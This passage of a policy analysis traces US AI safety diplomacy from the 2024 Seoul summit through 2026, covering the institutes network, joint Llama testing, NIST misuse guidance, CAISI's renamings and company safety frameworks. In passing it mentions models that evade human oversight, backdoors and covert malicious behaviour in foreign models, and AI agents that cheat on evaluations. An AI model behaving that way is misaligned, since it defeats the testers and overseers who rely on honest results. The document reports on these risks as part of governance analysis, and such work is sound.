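- $3 million from the Knight Foundation, $1 million from the AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropies support, and $250,000 from the Omidyar Network.

The department's total includes only one year of South Korea's money, which would come to $7.2 million over four years, almost twice the American contribution. The American money was for AI work in developing countries generally, including work on synthetic content. None of the pledges was for a secretariat or for shared tests of severe risks.

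Synthetic content was a partly sensible place to start, because it was already causing harm and every member could contribute without access to secret models. But it was not closely related to the Ministerial Statement's concerns about weapons and models escaping human control. For those risks, the administration relied more on the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a domestic group it announced just before the meeting. The US AI Safety Institute chaired the taskforce, whose members came from defence, energy, homeland security and health agencies. Its subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, as well as cyberattacks, which the ministers in Seoul had left out.

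Asked in San Francisco about mandatory testing of advanced AI systems, Dario Amodei of Anthropic supported it unequivocally, TIME reported, though he added that "we also need to be really careful about how we do it".

### What the network learned from testing Llama

The network could also discuss a joint test that the American, British and Singaporean institutes had run in October and November on Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. They described the results in the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

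They chose three public benchmarks that had little to do with severe risk: school mathematics problems, reading comprehension and a test in fourteen languages. They acknowledged that the first two were probably too easy for current models. This mattered little because they wanted to learn whether three institutes could run the same test and get the same results.

The American, British and Singaporean teams' scores on the mathematics problems at first differed by more than five percentage points, even though all three teams had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The teams shared their code and reviewed the model's answers together. They traced the gap to differences in the length of answer they allowed and in how their software picked out the final number. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent, close to the American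 96.4 and the British 94.8.

In the reading test, some questions had no answer in the passage, and a good model should say so. The institutes deliberately used different prompts. The American team spent extra time refining its prompt and had the model reason before answering. It scored 82.7, while Singapore scored 77.5 and Britain 73.3.

The scoring rule helps explain why instructions can matter so much. The institutes used the F1 score, which combines precision (here, the share of words in the model's answer that match the reference answer) with recall (the share of the reference answer's words that the model includes). The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If the reference answer has four words and the model includes all four in a ten-word sentence, its recall is 1 but its precision is 0.4, so it scores about 57 out of 100. A model with the same knowledge could score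 100 if told to answer as briefly as possible.

In the multilingual test, which only the American institute ran, the model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The testers had written their reasoning examples in English, which may have widened the gap. They concluded that native speakers from other member countries could help design fairer tests.

The exercise is good evidence for Kelly's argument for the network. Three competent teams using the same public model and a standard benchmark needed weeks of cooperation to agree on a score. Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to score, so governments that compare results without this kind of work could easily mislead each other. The network planned a broader exercise before the Paris summit and published the results in February 2025. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation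 AI models* (2025) lists nine participants, not including the United States.

### Thresholds in the misuse guidance

The US AI Safety Institute's draft guidance on misuse, published two months after the Seoul summit, was the administration's most detailed treatment of thresholds. Under its seven objectives, which follow a model's life cycle, developers should anticipate misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk of misuse, reduce that risk before release, monitor for misuse afterwards and report publicly on what they have done.

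The U.S. AI Safety Institute built the process around "threat profiles". Each describes who might misuse the model, for what task, and which of the model's abilities would help. In the earlier example, one profile might be an untrained person trying to make a biological weapon. Before training, the company would estimate how often people might try this, how much harm they could do and, judging by similar models, how capable the model was likely to be. It would then set a threshold for that profile. After training, it could start with cheap automated tests and move on to expensive ones, such as the trial with 100 volunteers, if the first results were worrying or unclear.

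The draft also recommends that the people who test safeguards by attacking the model be independent of the developer, have at least as much information as a real attacker, and get extra help if they have less time or skill. If a company's volunteers fail to defeat a filter in one afternoon, that is little evidence that a terrorist would fail in six months.

In January 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute published a second draft, which was softer in several places.

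| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Set a risk threshold for each threat profile | Match expected capabilities to mitigations, considering the company's "risk tolerances" |
| Risk too high before release | Modify, delay or cancel the release | Modify or delay it |
| Safeguards not sufficient | Possibly not develop the model at all | Possibly change the plan, including by delaying development |
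| Seoul company commitments | Not in the recommended practices | Consider aligning public reports with them |

The change in planning helps by bringing the guidance closer to the capability thresholds that Schuett and colleagues had recommended. But the institute no longer told developers to define a threshold for each threat, and a "tolerance" that a company only considers is harder for outsiders to check.

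The second draft also puts more weight on "marginal risk", meaning the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with other tools, including existing models. Suppose 10 of the 100 volunteers succeed with a search engine, 40 with a model already on the market and 45 with the new one. The new model adds only five to the existing model's total, so withholding it would protect few people. But if five companies, one after another, each released a model that added seven, the number would rise from 10 to 45 without any single release looking especially dangerous. A fixed threshold would catch this rise, which might be missed if the baseline moved up with each release.

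More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society had commented on the first draft, according to NIST. The SIIA, a software industry association, wanted the institute to label practices "aspirational" where it could not yet give technical guidance. The institute did not adopt the label but added a note that some objectives might be hard to achieve fully. The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open models, said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The new draft included more advice for developers who publish their models' weights.

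The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, said in *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) that future guidance would have to cover accidents and misalignment. The second draft of the misuse guidance still excluded accidental harm. The administration had therefore drafted guidance on the first kind of severe risk in the Ministerial Statement, help with weapons, but had little to offer on the second, models that evade human oversight. The misuse guidance was still unfinished when Biden left office.

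### The missing threshold proposals

The ministers in Seoul had hoped to develop proposals on severe-risk thresholds before the French summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, but by then they had only a consultation, an expert survey and a general statement on risk assessment.

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies that includes the United States, held the consultation. In *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, the OECD's secretariat invited views on the possibilities and limits of thresholds by 10 September 2024, a deadline later extended to 1 October. Researchers also asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements on the subject. In November, two of the researchers and an OECD official presented early results to a group of experts, according to the OECD (2025).

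*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) shows that the experts were far from a proposal. They generally agreed that several groups should have a say in setting thresholds, and that different types of threshold should serve different purposes. But they were divided on how to set thresholds, how many there should be and what role computing power should play, and a government would have needed answers to these questions to write a threshold for biological weapons.

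The United States came closest to a joint position in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), issued on the first day in San Francisco. The members said risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Under "actionable", they suggested estimating risk against criteria "such as tolerance levels or thresholds" and using example scenarios to show when risk would be too high. They provided no thresholds or scenarios, and each member kept the "flexibility" to assess risks in its own way, so a government could follow all six principles without deciding how much risk was too much.

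Shortly before the Paris summit, the Centre for Future Generations was still urging governments to "take first steps" towards international thresholds. It recommended starting with descriptions in words and improving them over time. This was probably achievable, since the ministers' Seoul statement already contained two such descriptions.

France made the adoption of AI the main theme of the Paris summit, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, complained that the programme included no follow-up from the companies that had promised safety frameworks in time for Paris. The OECD and the British institute organised a session on thresholds at a conference held alongside the summit. In the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, the organisers described a continuing discussion of "whether" thresholds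 could be useful, although the ministers in Seoul had planned nine months earlier to identify them.

The Biden administration left office three weeks before the deadline, and its successor declined to sign the Paris declaration. But the Biden administration could have published its own proposal in the autumn. It had the staff and the TRAINS Taskforce, and it had already explained in its misuse draft how a company should set a threshold. Disagreement among experts is a fair excuse for not having a final number, but a weaker one for not suggesting a provisional number that other governments could criticise.

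### Objections in Congress

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to the San Francisco meeting. In a letter to Attorney General Merrick Garland on 21 November 2024, he complained of foreign influence on American AI policy. He asked whether the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for foreign interests to disclose it. The centre was helping the British institute run another conference in San Francisco that week, on companies' safety frameworks.

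The administration does not appear to have answered the letter publicly before it left office. Raimondo had addressed the related worry that safety work would hold American companies back, telling the meeting that "safety is good for innovation". Her department also argued that the network would help avoid a "patchwork" of rules in different countries.

These are reasonable arguments for the network, but they do not address Cruz's legal question. The centre's influence on the misuse guidance, at least, was easy to see, because its researchers had commented openly on the draft. American industry groups that wanted different changes had also commented openly.

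Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, was more supportive of the meeting but also saw it partly as a contest. In a recorded message, he said the Chinese Communist Party must not get to "write the rules of the road", according to TIME. The day before the meeting, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to race for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every field. Neither party would have given much help to a president who wanted to bring China into the network.

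### Export restrictions on Zhipu

On 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced it was adding Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries to the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to supply listed companies with goods, software or technology covered by American export rules. The department said Zhipu's AI research was helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis.

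Zhipu's safety framework was due in less than four weeks under the Seoul company commitments. The same day, another part of the department released the second misuse draft, which encouraged developers to consider those commitments in their public reports.

The two decisions did not conflict legally. The company commitments gave Zhipu no claim on the United States, and the restrictions did not stop it from publishing a framework or testing its models. Published research is generally exempt from American export rules, so Zhipu could still read the US institute's guidance. But an American developer might now need a licence from a government that regarded Zhipu as a military risk before it could share unpublished work with the company, such as its methods for protecting model weights or for testing whether its models could help with biological weapons.

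The restrictions may have been justified. A company can take sensible precautions against terrorists and still help its own country's armed forces, and the Seoul commitments did not cover military use. But the restrictions further reduced US contact with the only Chinese developer that had made the same safety promises as OpenAI and Google.

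## What the Trump administration kept and dropped, 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Over the next two years his administration dropped safety from the stated aims of its AI diplomacy. It kept government testing of advanced models and membership of the network of safety institutes, two of the American positions from Seoul, but altered both.

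### The revocation of Executive Order 14110

The AI order was one of 78 orders and memoranda that Trump revoked, most of which had nothing to do with technology. In the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), he complained about diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but gave no reason for revoking the AI order in particular.

Trump gave the reason three days later in a second order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He described the earlier policies as barriers to innovation and made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told three advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The United States had therefore abandoned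 its definition of a dual-use foundation model and the reporting duties Biden had attached to it.

The White House later called Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful" in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). "Overreaching" is a strong word for Biden's order, which used a defence law to make companies hand over information but gave officials no power to block or delay a model. The US AI Safety Institute survived the order's revocation, but its future was unclear for several months.

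### The refusal to sign in Paris

Other governments heard the new position on 11 February 2025, when Vice President JD Vance spoke at the Paris summit, the successor to Seoul. He had not come to talk about AI safety, he said, but about "AI opportunity", as Nover (2025), in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, reported. Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) times the speech at about fifteen minutes. Vance had four priorities, according to Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a law firm's summary:

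- to keep American AI technology the global gold standard;
- to avoid excessive regulation;
- to keep ideological bias out of AI;
- to make AI's growth good for workers.

Vance's line that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" drew the most attention, and The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* put it at the top of its transcript. He also said this did not mean all concerns about safety "go out the window", according to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. He complained that too much caution holds back innovation and encourages censorship.

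The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) reported that more than 60 governments did sign, including China. At Seoul, the United States had joined the ministers' statement and China had not.

Neither country immediately gave its reasons, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). A British spokesperson later complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance", and CSIS noted that the American reasons were very different. The signatories wanted AI to be "sustainable for people and the planet" and, in the version that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, tied their work to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Three weeks earlier, Trump had attacked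 climate policy and the word "inclusion" in the same order that ended Biden's AI policy, so he was unlikely to approve a statement with this title.

Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reported strong criticism of both refusals. For severe risks, the missing signature mattered less than the critics suggested, because the statement was mostly about access and sustainability. It mattered more that the United States brought no proposal on thresholds, which the ministers in Seoul had hoped to have ready by then. The US AI Safety Institute, which could have written one, had no part in the summit, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

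### The safety institute becomes CAISI

The title of the Axios story indicates that the administration was still considering a name for the institute that included "safety" at the end of May 2025. An early draft of the announcement gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before, including engagement with other countries.

On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This was an odd description of the institute, which had never regulated anyone and whose guidance on misuse was voluntary and still in draft.

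The table compares the centre's new duties with the goals that Gina Raimondo's department had set out at the time of the Seoul summit.

| Subject | US AI Safety Institute, May 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| American models | Tests of the most advanced models, with developers' consent | Voluntary, unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as cyber, biological and chemical ones |
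| Foreign models | Not among its three goals | Assessments of "adversary" systems, including security flaws and foreign influence |
| Guidance | Evaluations and ways of reducing risk | Measuring and improving security, and help with voluntary industry standards |
| Role abroad | To lead a network working on shared tests | To guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and ensure US dominance of AI standards |

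CAISI kept the first of the two severe risks in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, AI help with chemical and biological weapons. It also has a clear duty to test for cyberattacks, which the ministers left out. Its list of risks omits the second, models that evade human oversight. The closest duty is to look for backdoors and other "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems, whereas the ministers made no distinction by country. The words "such as" in the list leave CAISI free to study other risks, and its staff have written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations.

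Outsiders disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a release from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie said the new centre continued the institute's "core mission under a new name". In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a move from long-term risk reduction and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. The centre's testing duties support MacKenzie's reading, but Carvao's fits its role abroad much better. Raimondo had wanted common tests that other countries could use in their own rules, while Lutnick wanted an agency that would argue against some of those rules.

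NIST later removed "safety" from the name of its AI consortium as well, and gave the group a new focus on innovation and adoption.

### Early access to models, with fewer public results

Testing became more important to the administration in 2026, but also more secretive. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which lets companies voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving other partners access. National security agencies were to design a framework for evaluating the risks, according to the law firm McDermott's guide, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order's aims as promoting innovation, strengthening cyber defences and protecting American technology from foreign adversaries.

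Biden's order required companies to report the results of their own tests. Under Trump's order, the government asks companies for the model itself, but they can refuse. A month with a model would help testers, because NIST called its 2024 findings on Claude and o1 preliminary, partly because it had too little time.

The White House finalised the framework on 3 August without publishing it. It did not disclose how it would measure risk or when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). If the framework contains thresholds for severe risk, neither the other governments that planned at Seoul to identify thresholds nor the academics and civil society groups that the ministers had promised to involve have a public way to compare them with other countries' thresholds.

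Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The same story described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

On 30 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina asked Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, to let the centre publish again. Biden's officials had created the centre, but Budd defended it by appealing to the Trump administration's own goal of American leadership. The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) presents publication as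 a way to keep America's competitive edge. In the letter itself, the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), he praised the centre's work with leading laboratories and its public reports on the capabilities and security flaws of Chinese models.

Other critics were less concerned with competition. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, thought few people would object to the cyber defence measures in isolation but found the order weak on transparency and accountability. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the administration's "contradictory impulses" undermined trust in its oversight. One of its examples was a "chaotic federal ban" in June on foreigners using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 model. Although the administration had promised to interfere less with the industry, the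 ban was a much stronger intervention than anything in the Seoul texts.

Later that month, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said the administration views danger "in a practical way," in terms of threats to infrastructure and cybersecurity. He also described a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing the most advanced models (The National, 2026). This view of danger has the advantage of focusing on harms that testers can measure, but it gives less attention to the dangers for which the ministers in Seoul had wanted more evidence, such as highly agentic models that escape their operators' control.

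### CAISI's work in late 2026

By late October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost exactly the duties that Lutnick announced in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

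An Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described the centre as weak, with no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director had lasted only days in April and the next a few months, and the head of NIST then took over temporarily. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that officials might alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. By then Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to deal with AI, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

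The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but some work appeared after the June pause. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, signed the Seoul company commitments, and Biden's Commerce Department put it under export restrictions. Either the pause covered only American models, or officials made an exception for a Chinese one. Either way, the public would learn more from the US government about the flaws of Chinese models than about those of American ones.

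A second result came on 28 October, when the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject. The questions are realistic and ambiguous, whereas most earlier tests used openly harmful requests. A question might be about a synthesis method that could produce either a useful material or a dangerous one.

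Scale ran about 30 advanced models on the questions. The typical model answered about half correctly, and the best about 67 percent. A correct answer may help a poisoner as well as a chemist, so a higher score may also mean more risk. The more useful finding is that models did not refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, although researchers had expected them to. Even when models recognised a question as potentially dual-use, they usually answered it.

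On 24 November the centre asked for comments, due by 22 February 2027, on NIST's draft guidance *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the help a person gets from a model beyond what they could already do. The Seoul ministers had treated such help with chemical and biological weapons as a severe risk but had not defined it. CAISSI was now working on how to measure it, although the president avoided the vocabulary of the ministers' statement.

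### The network under a new name

The United States also stayed in the network of safety institutes that Raimondo had announced. In December 2025 its members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Raimondo's department had wanted the American institute to lead the network, and the institute had been its first chair.

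The network still has the ten members it had at its first meeting, in November 2024, but its purpose is narrower. Raimondo had spoken of coordination on safety science "and governance", whereas the UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a new focus on the science behind evaluations. The change may not have been entirely an American demand. The British institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its own name in 2025, and technical work was always the part of the plan members could most easily agree on.

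NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives the administration's reasons for staying. CAISI took part to advance technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Raimondo had also wanted like-minded countries to write the rules, but she spoke of human rights and safety. NIST added that the members' early consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work, including its draft guidance on automated tests. Membership therefore gave Washington an easy way to spread its methods abroad.

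The network's most recent public meeting appears to be one in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference. It coincided with the completion of the network's first guide to good practice, written for independent evaluators. According to the UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers four subjects:

- how to define the purpose of a test and choose suitable benchmarks;
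- how to make results comparable, including the model's settings and the scoring rules;
- how to draw out a model's full abilities;
- how to keep records and find errors in the test.

The second subject is the problem the American, British and Singaporean testers had with Llama in 2024. The members have since used that experience to develop advice for other evaluators, which is progress on the Seoul Statement of Intent.

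Three members of the network published companion papers. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of models alone, and Canada's wrote about how much evaluators should disclose. France's advised evaluators with limited resources to start by asking what decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. The members have no common answer to this question for severe risks, because their governments never agreed on a threshold. They planned to work on AI agents next.

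### Sovereignty and exports instead of global governance

Outside the network, American officials argued against international rules for AI. In Incheon, South Korea, in August 2025, Kratsios said that progress lay in "sovereignty and independence, not global governance and technocratic control" (Kratsios, 2025, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*). He told the Pacific economies that they could follow "the European model of fear and overregulation" and fall behind, or make a deal with the United States.

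The deal was a package of American chips, data storage, models and applications, with loans, guarantees and other government finance to help pay for it. Kratsios said he had come to discuss technology that was ready to use, not technology that "may arise tomorrow". The Seoul texts were largely about future technology. Kratsios also argued that overregulation encourages centralisation and censorship.

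This was an attractive offer to countries that wanted computing power more than a declaration. But it fails as an argument against the Seoul texts, which set up no global authority and let each government choose its own rules. A government could reject everything Kratsios called global governance and still share tests for biological weapons, as the United States was doing through the network.

Leaving such discussions to others also has a drawback. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a UN forum on AI that was gaining ground in 2026 and had a second session due in New York in May 2027. It also describes Chinese ambitions to build a separate structure for AI governance. The administration still endorsed some international text. Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports that the United States and China were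 among 86 countries that endorsed a voluntary declaration at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and that critics found the declaration too generic to protect the public.

### The Joint Statement on AI Opportunity

The administration produced its own alternative in June 2026, at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for AI and semiconductors. The State Department published the declaration and its signatories on 26 June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The table compares the declaration, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, with the Seoul Declaration.

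| Subject | Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Joint Statement, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aims | Safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals" | "entrepreneurship and innovation for our mutual prosperity" |
| Regulation | Interoperable rules and a "risk-based approach" | A "pro-growth regulatory environment" |
| Companies | A particular responsibility for developers of frontier AI | More capital, computing power and partnerships |
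| Public bodies | Support for safety institutes and supervisory bodies | No mention |
| Cooperation | Safety research and networks of institutes | Minerals, energy, chips, data centres and exports |
| Values | "democratic values, the rule of law and human rights" | "entrepreneurship, innovation, and the rule of law" |

The Joint Statement does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". The closest it comes is a call for AI that is "secure and trusted". For the most part, it keeps innovation, one of the three goals in the Seoul Declaration, and drops the other two. Of the three values in the last row, it keeps only the rule of law.

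Both texts require little, and neither obliges a government to change its laws. The 2026 signatories "aim", "plan", "seek" and "intend", much as the leaders and ministers did in 2024. Bean's article *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, from the think tank ORF America, records complaints that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Canada had joined the Seoul Declaration, and Mexico had joined the Ministerial Statement.

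Bean counts 35 signatories to the Joint Statement, while IANS's *S. Korean Vice FM attends Pax Silica Summit* (2026) gives 36. Either figure is more than three times the number of parties to the Seoul Declaration. South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, sent its vice foreign minister, Kim Jina, to the Pax Silica Summit, where she supported an "innovation-friendly" business environment. Many governments were evidently willing to back growth in 2026 after backing safety in 2024.

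One weakness of the new text is that its signatories want "trusted" models but propose no way to decide which models deserve trust. A government that buys an American AI package will want to know whether the model leaks data or helps criminals, and the seller's word is not good evidence. Elizabeth Kelly argued at CSIS in 2024 that safety leads to trust and trust leads to adoption, which would have suited an export programme well. The shared tests she wanted still exist in the network, but the Joint Statement does not refer to them.

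### Whether the United States withdrew from the Seoul texts

The United States does not appear to have formally withdrawn from the Seoul Declaration, its Statement of Intent or the Ministerial Statement, but American officials stopped citing them.

Neither of Trump's orders in January 2025 mentions the Seoul texts. The review he ordered covered agency actions taken under Biden's executive order. An official could perhaps have stretched this to include diplomacy, but no published decision did so. Vance made fun of the word "safety" in the title of the Bletchley summit and did not mention Seoul. Kratsios did not mention the Seoul summit either when he spoke in South Korea little more than a year after it.

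NIST's short history of the network, published in February 2026, is the clearest sign of how far the Seoul texts had faded. In this account, CAISI founded the network in November 2024, although the centre did not have that name until seven months later. The history leaves out Raimondo's announcement in May 2024 and the Statement of Intent, in which ten countries and the EU first declared the ambition to create such a network at the Seoul summit.

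Saying nothing was easier for the administration than formally withdrawing. The texts were non-binding, so withdrawal would have had no legal effect, and it might have raised awkward questions about why the United States was still in the network and still testing models for chemical and biological dangers. Because the United States joined the Ministerial Statement and never disowned it, allies can still quote it to American officials, and a future administration could start citing it again without asking Congress or the other signatories.

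## The company commitments since February 2025

The only promise with a deadline in the Seoul commitments was that each company would publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. Six of the nine American signatories did so, xAI published only a draft, and IBM and Inflection AI still had no framework at the end of the year. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reached thresholds in their own frameworks, which tested the more important promises. California required large developers to publish a framework from January 2026. In September the Trump administration obtained new voluntary pledges, which do not mention thresholds.

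### Who published a framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had safety frameworks when the Seoul summit opened. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) listed four companies with frameworks in September 2024, these three and Magic, which had not yet signed the commitments. The other thirteen original signatories then had five months left to publish theirs.

| American signatory | First framework | Ready for the Paris summit |
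|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Yes |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes |
| Google | May 2024 | Yes |
| Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | February 2025 | Yes |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version in August | Draft only |
| IBM and Inflection AI | None by December 2025 | No |

xAI promised to revise its draft within three months and missed that date too. Inflection had lost two of its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit, so it was hardly a frontier developer when it signed. IBM mostly makes smaller models for businesses and may have thought it had little to put in a framework. But it had signed the promise anyway.

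The deadline had some effect. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least twelve companies with frameworks, more than half of which had announced them that year. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had published nothing, including all three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai.

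By December 2025, nine of the eleven American signatories had a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries. The eleven include Nvidia and Magic, which joined in February 2025. The difference does not prove that American companies were more careful, since several of them had invented the practice that the others were being asked to copy.

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

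The best-known accusation against an American signatory concerned Google's reporting of safety tests. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 but did not publish detailed safety test results for more than a month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI and reported by TIME. They wanted the company to publish its safety evaluations on a fixed timetable and name the outside bodies that had tested each model.

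Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It told TIME that its models, including Gemini 2.5, go through rigorous safety checks, some by the British institute and other outside testers.

The reply did not really answer the complaint, which was mainly about when the public could see the results. However, the companies had promised in paragraph VII to report publicly on how they were carrying out the commitments, without saying how soon after a release. Google had also called the March version experimental, and the commitments do not define deployment. A reasonable person could think that a model millions of people can use has been deployed, and that those people should be able to read about its risks the same day. Google could still argue that it had technically kept its promise, and nobody had the authority to settle the disagreement.

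### What the frameworks actually promise

Counting the frameworks doesn't measure their quality. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI scored all twelve on 65 weighted criteria and published a quotation and a reason for each score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

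The researchers based these low scores on standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed risks for decades, rather than on the Seoul text. A score of 18 percent therefore does not mean that a company broke 82 percent of its promises. The researchers also scored what companies had written, not what they did, and a company with a vague framework may behave cautiously. They acknowledged that scoring involves judgement.

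Existing practice at other AI companies is a fairer standard. For each criterion, the researchers took the highest score that any of the twelve companies had earned. A company that adopted all the practices behind those scores would get 54 percent, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
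| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, even though it depends least on new science. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on having internal auditors check safety decisions.

Some of the findings bear directly on the Seoul paragraphs:

- **Thresholds (paragraph II).** Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a condition that anyone could measure.
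- **Mitigations (paragraph III).** Companies tended to promise that they would develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. For loss of control over a model, most described research they hoped to do.
- **Stopping (paragraph IV).** Most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like a pause in development, and it was unclear who could make or veto the decision.

The first of these comes closest to breaking the commitments, because the companies had promised thresholds against which a model could be assessed. The phrase "as appropriate" appears repeatedly in the commitments, so companies that hedged their frameworks in the same way had some excuse.

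Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks in later versions without a clear justification. At Seoul, the companies had kept the right to change their approach but promised to explain any changes. Several also measured risk relative to what competitors had released. If every company does this, each can justify lower standards by pointing to the others, and risk can rise in small steps that a fixed threshold would catch.

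Companies had also made uneven progress on some of the practices they affirmed alongside the eight paragraphs. In a study of earlier voluntary commitments cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, companies did best at showing where content came from, for instance with watermarks, and worst at securing model weights, which matters more for severe risk.

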